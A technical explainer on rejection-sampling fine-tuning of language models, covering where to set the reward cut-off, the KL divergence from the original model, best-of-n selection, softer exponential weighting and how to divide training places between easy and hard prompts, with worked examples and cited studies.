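# Selecting high-reward samples for fine-tuning: where to set the threshold and what repeated training on a model's own outputs does

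## The procedure and the choices it leaves open

Filtered fine-tuning is a method for improving a language model by training it on its own best responses. Developers sample many responses to a set of prompts, score each one, and train the model further on those that score well. They need prompts and a way to tell better responses from worse, but no human-written answers. Most papers call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces that name to computational statistics, where someone who cannot sample from a complicated distribution samples from a simpler one and discards the samples that fail a test. In fine-tuning, the simpler distribution is the model's current output, and the complicated one is good responses only.

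### Policies, fine-tuning and scorers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) call this distribution a policy and write it π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The same prompt can produce a different response each time, and a good response that the model gives once in fifty attempts will turn up if someone samples often enough.

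Supervised fine-tuning changes the policy by example. Developers supply pairs of prompt and response, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the supplied responses more probable. In symbols, it minimises

L = − Σ log π(y | x),

where the sum runs over the supplied pairs. The prompt's own tokens usually stay out of the loss, so that the model learns to answer prompts and not to write them. The formula has no term for how good y is. A flawed response that slips into the training set pulls on the parameters just as a sound one does.

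The scorer gives each response a number, the reward, and is the only part of the procedure that measures quality. For mathematics, code and other work with checkable results, the scorer can be a verifier, a program that checks a response against a known answer or a set of tests and returns pass or fail. For everything else, developers train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would judge a response to be. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the network learns scores r such that the probability that they prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 2.3 means little without the rewards of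 other responses to the same prompt.

### One round with ten responses

One round of filtered fine-tuning has four steps: sample responses, score them, select some, and fine-tune the model on those. In an invented example, the prompt is "A shop takes 20% off a £50 coat, then 10% off the reduced price. What does the coat cost?" and the right answer is £36. The model generates ten responses, and a reward model scores each one, here from 0 to 1 for ease of reading. The table below lists the responses from highest reward to lowest.

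| Response | Answer | Verifier | Reward | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished explanation that adds the discounts to make 30% | £35 | fail | 0.94 | keep | keep | keep |
| Two clear steps | £36 | pass | 0.91 | keep | keep | drop |
| Multiplies 0.8 by 0.9 first | £36 | pass | 0.83 | keep | keep | drop |
| Two terse steps | £36 | pass | 0.72 | keep | keep | drop |
| Goes astray, then corrects itself | £36 | pass | 0.63 | keep | keep | drop |
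| Bare answer, no working | £36 | pass | 0.55 | keep | drop | drop |
| Right method, slip in the subtraction | £34 | fail | 0.47 | keep | drop | drop |
| Takes both discounts off the full price | £35 | fail | 0.41 | keep | drop | drop |
| Adds the discounts, no explanation | £35 | fail | 0.34 | keep | drop | drop |
| Stops after the first discount | £40 | fail | 0.22 | keep | drop | drop |

The cut-off is the reward that a response must reach to stay in the training set, and the kept fraction, q, is the share of responses that reach it. In this example, a cut-off of 0.6 gives q = 0.5, and one of 0.92 gives q = 0.1. As q falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1, the average reward of the kept responses rises from 0.60 to 0.81 to 0.94. The share of correct answers goes from 50% to 80% to 0%, because the only response left at q = 0.1 is fluent but wrong. The numbers are contrived, and a decent reward model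 would seldom score a wrong answer highest on such an easy sum, but it can happen wherever the scorer is imperfect.

If the developer replaces the reward model with the verifier, they keep the five samples that pass. Any cut-off between fail and pass selects the same five, so the developer can't choose q, which is determined by the difficulty of the prompt. The selected samples include the bare "£36", which is treated the same as the worked solutions.

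The fourth step, fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to produce the selected responses. In practice there are thousands of prompts, and the developer must also decide whether to compare each response only with others to the same prompt or with the whole pool.

Keeping only the highest-scoring of n responses, so that q = 1/n, is called best-of-n. Developers also use best-of-n without any training, by drawing n responses to a user's question and returning the best. This leaves the model unchanged but requires n samples for every question. Filtered fine-tuning draws the samples once, for training, and aims to make the model write something like its own best response on the first attempt.

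### Where the method came from

The idea of turning reward into supervised learning is older than language models. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) let simulated robot arms try out movements, then fitted the controller to those attempts by regression, weighting each attempt by a transformed version of its reward. Poor attempts count for less instead of being removed by a cut-off.

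*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) added a feedback loop called expert iteration. A slow tree search finds strong moves in the board game Hex, a fast network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the next search.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to reasoning in language models and replaced the search with a filter that keeps written reasoning if it ends in the known correct answer. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the result with the hint removed. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, replaced the answer check with a reward model, so the method could also be used on tasks without a right answer. They kept the highest-scoring of K responses to each prompt.

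ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) appeared the same year and split each round into two stages, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes as growing a dataset and improving the policy on it. ReST reuses each batch of samples for several improvement steps, raising the cut-off each time. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified this to one improvement step per batch and restarted every round from the base model, before any filtered fine-tuning. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the abbreviation RFT for rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. To add variety to the training data, they sampled up to 100 solutions per question, kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations and added these to the human-written set.

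Zelikman and colleagues also related the filter to reinforcement learning. If the aim is to maximise the expected pass rate, the gradient is the average, over sampled responses, of the reward (1 or 0) times the gradient of log π(y | x). Failures contribute zero, which leaves the fine-tuning gradient on the passes. STaR only approximates this gradient, because it uses the model's most probable response instead of random samples and makes many updates on one batch. After the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current model. Researchers call data on-policy when it comes from the current model, so filtered fine-tuning is on-policy only at the start of each round.

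### Present use

By 2025 the method had become a supporting step in longer training programmes. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) calls this kind of self-training common in post-training, the phase that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. It is often used between two stages of reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 by reinforcement learning until progress had nearly stopped. It then sampled and filtered that model's responses into a set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on them, and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

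Tencent's robotics and vision teams followed the same pattern in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. After the first reinforcement-learning stage, they drew four responses per query. They kept only responses whose reward reached a cut-off, which varied by type of task, and whose reasoning a second language model judged coherent. To guard against lucky guesses, they also favoured queries on which the surviving responses agreed. This left about a million examples. The teams used them to fine-tune the earlier pre-trained model rather than the reinforcement-learned model that had produced them, because they judged that the latter had become too narrow.

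Others use filtered fine-tuning as the first stage. *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, was trained first on the correct answers among its four attempts at each question and then, with reinforcement learning, on the questions it had missed all four times. In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to train an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, to operate a phone. They trained it only on attempts that passed a rule-based check for success. After three rounds, its success rate on a first attempt had risen from 37% to 73%.

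### Whose responses

That last figure comes only partly from self-improvement. In the first round, Lin and colleagues collected attempts from Qwen3-VL models of several sizes and used them to train a small model from the same family, with 4 billion parameters. That model began learning from its own attempts in the second round.

*Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) took all its training examples from a stronger model, Kimi K3, to train an agent that could work on a programming task for hours. Unit tests served as the verifier, and an attempt had to pass all of them to count. Zhang and colleagues call this stage rejection sampling fine-tuning, and it follows the same four steps, but the learning differs. A teacher's responses may contain moves that the student would almost never make, so training on them changes the student even without filtering. A model's own responses contain only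 what it can already do, so only filtering gives the training a direction. The rest of this account concerns training on a model's own responses, and results obtained with a teacher apply to it only in part.

### What the developer must decide

The four steps are easy to describe, but Lambert observes that the method has no standard implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well. Published versions differ at nearly every step.

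| Work | Source of candidates | Selection rule | Model fine-tuned | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | the model itself, one attempt per problem, a second with a hint | correct final answer | original model | until accuracy levels off |
| Dong and colleagues | the model itself, K per prompt | highest reward of the K | current model | until reward levels off |
| Yuan and colleagues | a fine-tuned version of the model, up to 100 per question | correct, one per distinct list of equations | pre-trained model | one |
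| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | a reinforcement-learned version of the model, 4 per query | cut-off by task type, plus checks on reasoning | pre-trained model | one |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kimi K3 | passes every test | base model | one |

A developer has to choose which candidates to gather, where to put the cut-off, which loss to train with and how many rounds to run. Nearly everyone uses the ordinary loss, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a different one in *RIFT*. They object that a hard cut-off wastes the rejected responses, so they train on every response, weighted by its reward. This is much like what Peters and Schaal did, except that bad responses get a negative weight and so become less probable. Simply multiplying the loss by the reward makes training collapse, because the loss can fall without limit as the probability of a bad response goes to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore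 changed the formula to keep the loss bounded, and they report better results on mathematical benchmarks than with the hard cut-off.

Where to set the cut-off is the hardest of these decisions for those who use one. If they keep every sample, the model just learns to copy itself, but if they keep very few, it learns from a handful of examples chosen by a scorer that can make mistakes.

With unlimited samples, training a model on its own unfiltered outputs would be harmless, since the model would be learning the distribution it already has. With a limited sample, it can make the model worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports fine-tuning GLM-4.6, a large Chinese model, on 1,181 self-generated records of agent work, once with a quality filter and once without. Across five benchmarks, the filtered version averaged 0.421 and the unfiltered one 0.205, well below the model's score before any fine-tuning.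 Both sets were the same size, so the gap comes from which examples were included. The paper attributes the unfiltered result to noise in the records. The small sample may also have contributed, since a thousand or so long records capture only roughly what a model does, and training on them can lose what they leave out.

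## How the kept fraction sets the training target

If samples were unlimited and the model could fit any distribution, fine-tuning on the kept responses would produce a single policy, the training target. The kept fraction determines how far this target is from the current model and how much more reward it earns. Real training stops short of the target, but the target still shows the direction in which a round of training moves the model and the most that round could achieve.

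### The policy above the cut-off

Take a single prompt, and let π be the model at the start of the round. Remove every response whose reward falls below the cut-off. The responses that remain have a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to one again:

π_q(y | x) = π(y | x) / q if y reaches the cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

Each kept response becomes 1/q times as likely, and the relative probabilities of the kept responses don't change. Suppose the ten answers about the discounted coat were the only ones the model could give, each with probability 0.1. If the verifier filters them, q is 0.5 and the probability of each of the five correct answers rises to 0.2.

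Fine-tuning moves the model π_θ toward π_q because the loss it minimises, averaged over kept responses, equals a constant plus the KL divergence KL(π_q ‖ π_θ). KL(P ‖ Q) is the average, over responses drawn from P, of ln(P/Q), the log of the ratio of a response's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is measured in nats and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the loss is lowest when π_θ equals π_q.

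The same definition gives the distance from the original model to the target. Every kept response is 1/q times likelier under π_q than under π, so

KL(π_q ‖ π) = ln(1/q),

which is 0.69 nats for the top half and 2.30 for the top tenth. Here q must be the true probability of reaching the cut-off. If no two responses have the same reward, the developer can place the cut-off to get any q they like. With ties they can't. If half of all responses share the top reward and the developer keeps a random fifth of those, they have kept a tenth of the samples, but the target is still the top half and the divergence is still 0.69 nats.

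Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other policy that always passes a filter is as close to the original. For any policy P that gives only passing responses,

KL(P ‖ π) = KL(P ‖ π_q) + ln(1/q),

and the first term on the right is positive unless P is π_q itself. For example, a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns full reward, just as π_q does. But if the model originally gave that answer once in a thousand attempts, the policy is 6.9 nats away. Reward alone can't separate the two policies, whereas filtering aims at the one that keeps the model's variety.

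*RL's Razor* (2025) describes a round of filtering and training as two projections. Filtering finds the policy closest to the current one among those that always pass. Training then looks for the policy closest to that target among those the model can represent. Alternating these steps is a form of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting models.

### Keeping everything

When q = 1, the target is the model itself, and the expected gradient is zero. Since ∇ ln π = ∇π / π, averaging the gradient over the model's own responses gives

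Σ π ∇ ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇ 1 = 0.

Training on a response raises its probability and lowers that of others, because probabilities must add up to one. If all samples are kept and they come from the model's unaltered distribution, these changes cancel on average. In a finite batch they cancel only roughly, which leaves random drift. Many developers sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and keeping all of those samples would teach the model this narrower distribution.

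For smaller values of q, the model's current chance of reaching the cut-off, Davis and Recht (2025) use the same algebra in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* to show that the gradient, averaged over responses that reach the cut-off, is the gradient of ln q. The first step of fine-tuning therefore raises ln q. If the model always reaches the cut-off, ln q is already at its maximum.

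### A floor under the expected reward

That result holds exactly only at the first step, because later steps reuse samples from a model that has since changed. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, cover the later steps with a lower bound. Let R be 1 for a response that reaches the cut-off and 0 for any other. The expected reward J of the model in training is then its chance of reaching the cut-off. To estimate J from the old model's samples, weight each sample by how much likelier it has become:

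J = average over responses from π of (π_θ / π) × R.

For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + ln x, with equality at x = 1. Putting the ratio π_θ / π in place of x gives

J ≥ q × (1 + average over kept responses of ln(π_θ / π)).

Since π stays fixed during the round, the right-hand side rises exactly as the fine-tuning loss on kept responses falls. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. At the start of the round, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the bound equals the true expected reward, q.

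The floor becomes less informative as training changes the model. If q = 0.1 and training reaches the target, the model passes every time, so J = 1, but the floor is only 0.1 × (1 + 2.30) = 0.33. Qin and Springenberg tighten the floor by reweighting the kept samples as training proceeds, a variant they call importance-weighted fine-tuning. In both versions, the guarantee covers whether samples pass the scorer, not their true quality.

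### Pass/fail rewards

When a verifier scores each response 0 or 1, every cut-off between those scores keeps the same responses, so the kept fraction q is the model's pass rate on the prompt. The target is 0.11 nats from the model's own distribution on a prompt it gets right 90% of the time, and 4.61 nats away on one it gets right 1% of the time. Discarding passing responses at random shrinks the training set without moving the target. Developers who want stricter selection have to add another test, as Tencent's teams did when they had a second model judge the reasoning.

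Pass rates also affect how much each prompt counts. According to Davis and Recht, averaging the gradient over each prompt's correct responses makes the overall objective close to the average logarithm of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, raising a prompt's pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

The number of samples limits this preference for hard prompts. If the developer draws M responses per prompt and skips prompts with no correct response, their formula weights a small improvement in the pass rate p by (1 − (1 − p)^M) / p, which never exceeds M. At a pass rate of 1% with ten samples, the weight is 9.6, versus 100 under the pure logarithm. If the developer pools the correct responses and counts each one equally, the weight is 1 for every prompt, and the first step raises the plain average pass rate.

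Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, or any other rescaling, to the plain pass rate. A sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would answer every question correctly under any of these objectives. In practice every model falls short of this, so the choice matters, but its effect across many prompts is hard to predict.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has no fixed cut-off. It keeps one response from every batch, good or bad, so the best of ten lands in the model's top tenth only about 65% of the time. To find its target, replace each reward with its quantile u, the share of the model's responses that score lower. If rewards never tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the factor by which best-of-n changes each response's probability:

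best-of-n probability = π(y | x) × n u^(n−1).

With n = 10, the best response becomes ten times as likely as before and a median response about a fiftieth as likely, so poor responses are rarer but still possible.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive two results from this formula. The first is the expected quantile, the integral of u × n u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1). This is also the win rate, the chance that the best of n beats a single fresh response. The second is the KL divergence from the original model, the average of ln(n u^(n−1)). Since ln u averages −1/n under best-of-n, the divergence is

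ln n − (n−1)/n.

For the best of ten, the win rate is 91% and the divergence is 1.40 nats.

The divergence formula is exact only for continuous rewards without ties. A language model has a countable set of responses, and it may give some of them often. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound, although many earlier papers had used it as an equality. It also shows that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 100 and a model that gives no response with a probability above one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02 nats.

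The formula's error can be large for short answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At best, best-of-n always returns the good one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100. The same happens with a verifier if half of the responses pass and the developer breaks ties at random.

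### What stricter selection gains

The table below compares fixed cut-offs with best-of-n when a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution. Gains are in standard deviations of the reward among the model's responses to that prompt. The last column gives the largest mean gain any policy could achieve at the same divergence.

| Selection | Samples per kept response | Mean gain | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain |
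|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Top 25% | 4 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Top 10% | 10 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 2.15 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 3.03 |
| Best of 2 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.69 |

Keeping the top half instead of everything raises the mean reward by 0.80 standard deviations and adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the original distribution. Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth takes ten times as many samples and adds another 2.30 nats, but raises the mean by 0.91 standard deviations. Going on to the top thousandth would raise it by 0.70. The gains shrink because the upper tail of a normal distribution thins so quickly that most responses above a high cut-off are only just above it. For example, the top 1% begins at 2.33 standard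 deviations above the overall mean and averages 2.67.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that these diminishing returns apply to any method of selection or training if very high rewards are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. The gain then can't exceed a constant multiple of the square root of the KL divergence. For normally distributed rewards, the limit is √(2 × KL) standard deviations, so doubling it takes four times the divergence.

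Best-of-n comes closer than a fixed cut-off to the highest reward possible at a given divergence from the original model. The best of ten and the top quarter diverge from that model about equally, but the best of ten raises the average reward by 1.54 standard deviations and the top quarter by 1.27. A fixed cut-off raises the probability of a response just above the threshold by the same factor as that of the best response, so part of the divergence comes from favoring mediocre responses. Gui and colleagues calculate that at any given divergence, best-of-n is within one percentage point of the highest possible win rate. However, the fixed cut-off produces more training data from the same number of samples, since the top quarter yields one example for every four samples and the best of ten yields one for every ten.

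The size of the gain depends on how much the rewards vary. If a model gives nearly the same response every time, the standard deviation is small and even the best of a hundred responses is barely better than the average. If scores have a maximum, gains level off sooner than the table suggests. The gains are also measured in the scorer's units, and Mroueh shows that true quality improves less when the scorer overestimates it.

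### The same change, token by token

A divergence of several nats can greatly change the probability of a whole response through small changes to the probability of each token. On kept responses, the original model's total loss exceeds the target's by ln(1/q), where q is the kept fraction, so the average gap per token is ln(1/q) divided by the response length. With q = 0.01 and responses of 200 tokens, that is 4.61/200, or 0.023 nats per token. Raising the probability of every token by about 2.3% makes a 200-token response a hundred times as likely.

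A loss curve will barely show such a change. The figure is still a useful limit, because no policy has a lower average loss on fresh kept responses than the target does. If the loss on the training examples falls much further than −ln(q)/length, the model is probably memorising those examples.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, prove a similar bound for text in general. A strict filter gives rejected text zero probability, which makes the loss on that text infinite, so they let each rejected text through with a small probability ε. The loss on any text then rises by at most −ln(ε)/length per token. Although ε is not the kept fraction, the arithmetic is the same. Reducing ε from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million nearly eliminates rejected text but only doubles the bound.

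If a filter wrongly rejected every text that mentioned a female actor, the loss per token on long documents would hardly change, though the model would almost stop writing about women in film. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that filtering has done no harm, so developers have to inspect whole responses.

### Softer selection

Exponential weighting replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual preference by multiplying the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. When the temperature β is very high, the weights are nearly equal and the target is close to the original model. As β approaches zero, the target concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. The resulting policy maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, which is the usual objective in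 reinforcement learning from human feedback. No policy at the same divergence has a higher mean reward, and with normally distributed rewards this one reaches the ceiling in the last column of the table.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, turn these weights into a rule for keeping or rejecting samples. They accept a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. Applied to the ten coat answers, with rewards from 0.94 down to 0.22, the rule gives these chances of acceptance on the first pass:

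| β | Reward 0.94 | Reward 0.91 | Reward 0.63 | Reward 0.22 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.7% | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 94% | 54% | 24% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 74% | 5% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

As β goes to zero, this rule becomes the familiar one of keeping the top few of a batch. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that keeping only the top few relies too much on the reward model, and they advise a low β only when the reward model is accurate. In the coat example, a polished wrong answer has the highest reward. Half of the unfiltered answers are correct, and among accepted answers the share would be about 60% at β = 0.5 but about 5% at β = 0.01.

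Their experiments used β = 0.5 to choose 8 of 64 candidate responses per prompt. They then trained on comparisons between the chosen responses instead of fine-tuning on the responses themselves, so their favourable results support the sampling rule only indirectly.

The effect of a given β depends on the rewards and the starting model. For pass/fail rewards, Dymetman calculates that a model with a 10% pass rate needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90%, while one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the desired pass rate and calculating β from it. For the weaker model, the divergence from the starting model is 1.76 nats at a 90% pass rate and 2.30 nats at 100%, so the last ten percentage points account for almost a quarter of the total.

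### Distilling best-of-n

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) treats training a model to imitate best-of-n, which it calls distillation, as matching a known distribution. The formula for that distribution provides more information than the winning samples do. The paper shows that, apart from a correction for repeated responses, best-of-n is the exponentially weighted policy whose reward is the logarithm of the quantile, with β = 1/(n−1). Increasing n therefore has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

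The logarithm makes best-of-n mainly a way of avoiding bad responses, because moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd counts as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Only the ranking of responses matters, so stretching the reward scale has no effect. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the scorer's flaws harder to exploit. They also note that taking the best of n from a model that already imitates best-of-n amounts to best-of-n² from the original. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that repeating this endlessly converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

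KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to match a target. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ model), which is large if the model rarely produces something that the target often does. Minimising it tends to spread the model over everything in the target. The backward divergence, KL(model ‖ target), is large if the model often produces something that the target rarely does. Minimising this one requires fresh samples from the model during training and amounts to reinforcement learning. It tends to concentrate the model on part of the target.

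With a hard cut-off, training can use only the forward divergence. Dymetman points out that the backward divergence is infinite, because a language model gives every response some probability while the filtered target gives rejected responses none. The best-of-n target has no such zeros, so Sessa and colleagues could combine the two divergences. They tested this on a model that summarised news articles, with n = 8 and a reward model that checked whether the article supported the summary. An equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the reward quantile about as much as training on the backward divergence alone. Training on the forward divergence alone produced lower reward.

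The choice of KL direction matters most when the model can't represent the target. Dymetman shows this with three-token sequences that pass if the first and last tokens match. The model being trained conditions only on the previous token, so it can't check the rule. Samples from the base model pass 35% of the time. The best possible forward fit raises this to 39% and keeps most of the variety. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty produces samples that almost always pass, but it puts 97% of the probability on one sequence and very little on the other eight valid ones. Real language models condition on the whole sequence so far and are far less limited, but researchers have proved that for some simple filters, no model of the usual kind can match the target exactly.

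*Decoupling KL and Trajectories (2026)* reports a similar trade-off in models that learn from a stronger teacher, where the target is the teacher's distribution. In one comparison on competition mathematics problems, the student reached about 45% accuracy with backward training and about 40% with forward training. After further reinforcement learning, the backward-trained student fell to about 36% and the forward-trained student rose to about 45%. The paper attributes the fall to a lack of variety, which left the backward-trained student little to explore. A model that learns from its own samples may behave differently, but the result suggests that accuracy straight after fine-tuning is a poor guide to which model will do better after reinforcement learning.

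Forward training also uses its data inefficiently. Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on best-of-n samples alone barely improved their model, although in theory it leads to the right target. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the worst response of each batch. They use the best-of-n formula to calculate that the log-probability gap between best and worst should widen on average by (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or about 18 nats for n = 8, and they add a loss term that pushes the model towards that gap. On dialogue data with n = 8, the BoNBoN model beat the original far more often than other methods' models did for a similarly small change in response length.

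## Gathering candidates and dividing the places between prompts

Before setting a cut-off, a developer has to choose the prompts, the number of responses to draw for each, and how to divide the places in the training set between prompts. The last choice is easy to overlook because the usual selection rules determine it implicitly.

### Prompts, samples and checks

The easiest source of prompts is the set used in earlier supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert warns that reusing all of it can cause overfitting. He reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used 2,048 prompts per round, generated 32 responses to each, and kept only the highest-scoring one. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that STaR generates only one response per prompt, so the model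 can't retry a problem it gets wrong without a hint.

Extra samples help only where a prompt's responses differ in reward, so *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, treats the gap between the highest and the median reward among those responses as the potential gain from selection. Drawing more samples raises the highest reward and leaves the median about the same.

Developers often check for problems that the reward doesn't cover. Yuan and colleagues used Python to check the arithmetic in each solution and discarded solutions with a miscalculation, even if the final answer was right. A verifier also has to find the answer before it can check it, so a correct answer in the wrong place usually fails, and a model trained on the samples that pass learns format along with content.

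Agreement between samples is another check, and it can replace the verifier when there is no answer key. The developer then treats the most common answer as correct. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ReST-EM, the method from *Beyond Human Data*, on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, using medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). One round raised average accuracy from 62.45% to 66.30% with majority answers and to 67.15% with the answer key. The loss from using majority answers is small on average, but it should be largest on hard prompts. If the right answer appears once in twenty samples, a wrong answer will usually be more common, and training then reinforces the mistake.

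### Top per prompt or top overall

In an invented example, a model gives five responses to each of four prompts, a reward model scores them, and the developer wants four training examples. The developer can take the highest-scoring response to each prompt or the four highest-scoring responses of all twenty.

| Prompt | Rewards | Average | Top per prompt | Top four overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 3.1, 2.9, 2.8, 2.6, 2.5 | 2.78 | 3.1 | 3.1, 2.9, 2.8 |
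| Convert 3.5 km to metres | 2.7, 2.4, 2.2, 1.9, 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Why are there two high tides a day? | 1.4, 0.9, 0.3, −0.2, −0.6 | 0.36 | 1.4 | none |
| Prove that √2 is irrational | 0.6, −0.3, −0.9, −1.1, −1.8 | −0.70 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules keep a fifth of the responses, but the overall rule takes three of its four from the question about Peru and none from the two hardest prompts. Its picks have a higher average reward, 2.88 against 1.95, but they beat the average response to the same prompt by only 0.29, compared with 0.84 for the per-prompt picks. The overall rule mostly selected responses to easy questions, which the model would have answered about as well without training.

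A further objection to ranking the whole pool is that a reward model's scores may not share a scale across prompts. The model's predictions depend only on differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards would leave the predictions unchanged. The comparison data therefore don't determine how high the rewards for one prompt should be relative to those for another. Since one network scores every prompt, the offsets aren't arbitrary, but they could reflect a prompt's topic or typical response length as easily as the quality of the answers. Lambert also points out that the preferred response in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, so people may have been choosing between two wrong answers.

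Subtracting each prompt's average reward before ranking the pool removes the offset. In the example, the four places then go to the best proof, the best two explanations of the tides and the best conversion. This rule favours prompts whose rewards vary most, which is useful if the variation reflects differences in quality and harmful if it comes from the scorer's errors.

Lambert suggests training a second model on randomly chosen responses to check whether the rewards are helping. If the model trained on high-reward responses does no better, the reward model or the samples are poor. Under the per-prompt rule, the comparison is fair because both runs cover the same prompts. Under the overall rule, a random draw from the pool also changes the mix of prompts, so a fairer control would randomly draw the same number of responses from each prompt as the reward-based selection did.

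### How pass/fail filtering favours easy prompts

A verifier's scores mean the same thing on every prompt, but keeping every pass still fills the training set with responses to easy prompts. If every prompt gets N samples, a prompt with pass rate p contributes N × p responses on average. With 64 samples, a pass rate of 0.9 yields about 58 kept responses and a pass rate of 0.05 yields about 3. Drawing more samples increases both numbers but leaves the ratio at 18 to 1.

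Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found this tilt toward easier problems in MetaMathQA, a popular set of machine-written solutions to competition problems. The original problems come in five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level has the most problems. Yet only 10.5% of the solutions in MetaMathQA were for the hardest level, and 51% of the problems at that level had no new solution. Zhong and colleagues saw the same tilt when models trained on their own responses. A 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts at more than 500 of about 8,300 medical questions.

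The tilt has a reasonable basis. According to Davis and Recht's analysis, counting every passing response equally makes the first training step raise the plain average pass rate. But developers usually take many steps on the same data. On the prompt with a 0.9 pass rate, the model is already close to the training target, so it soon has little left to learn from the 58 responses, and repeated passes over them mainly risk making it memorise their wording. The hard prompt, where the model has most to learn, supplies only three responses, about 5% of the examples.

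### Caps and extra sampling

The simplest remedy is to limit how many responses each prompt may contribute. With a cap of five, the easy prompt contributes five responses and the hard one still contributes about three, so the hard prompt's share rises from 5% to more than a third. ReST-EM used a cap of ten.

*Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge computer code, tested a cap on the number of correct responses per prompt. Training on every correct response gave an average score of 51.2, and allowing at most five per prompt gave 67.2. The paper attributes the lower score to overfitting to easy examples. Adding importance sampling and clipping, two stabilising techniques from reinforcement learning, gave only 60.4. A cap also makes the training set smaller, so part of the 16-point gain may come from less repetition overall rather than better balance between prompts.

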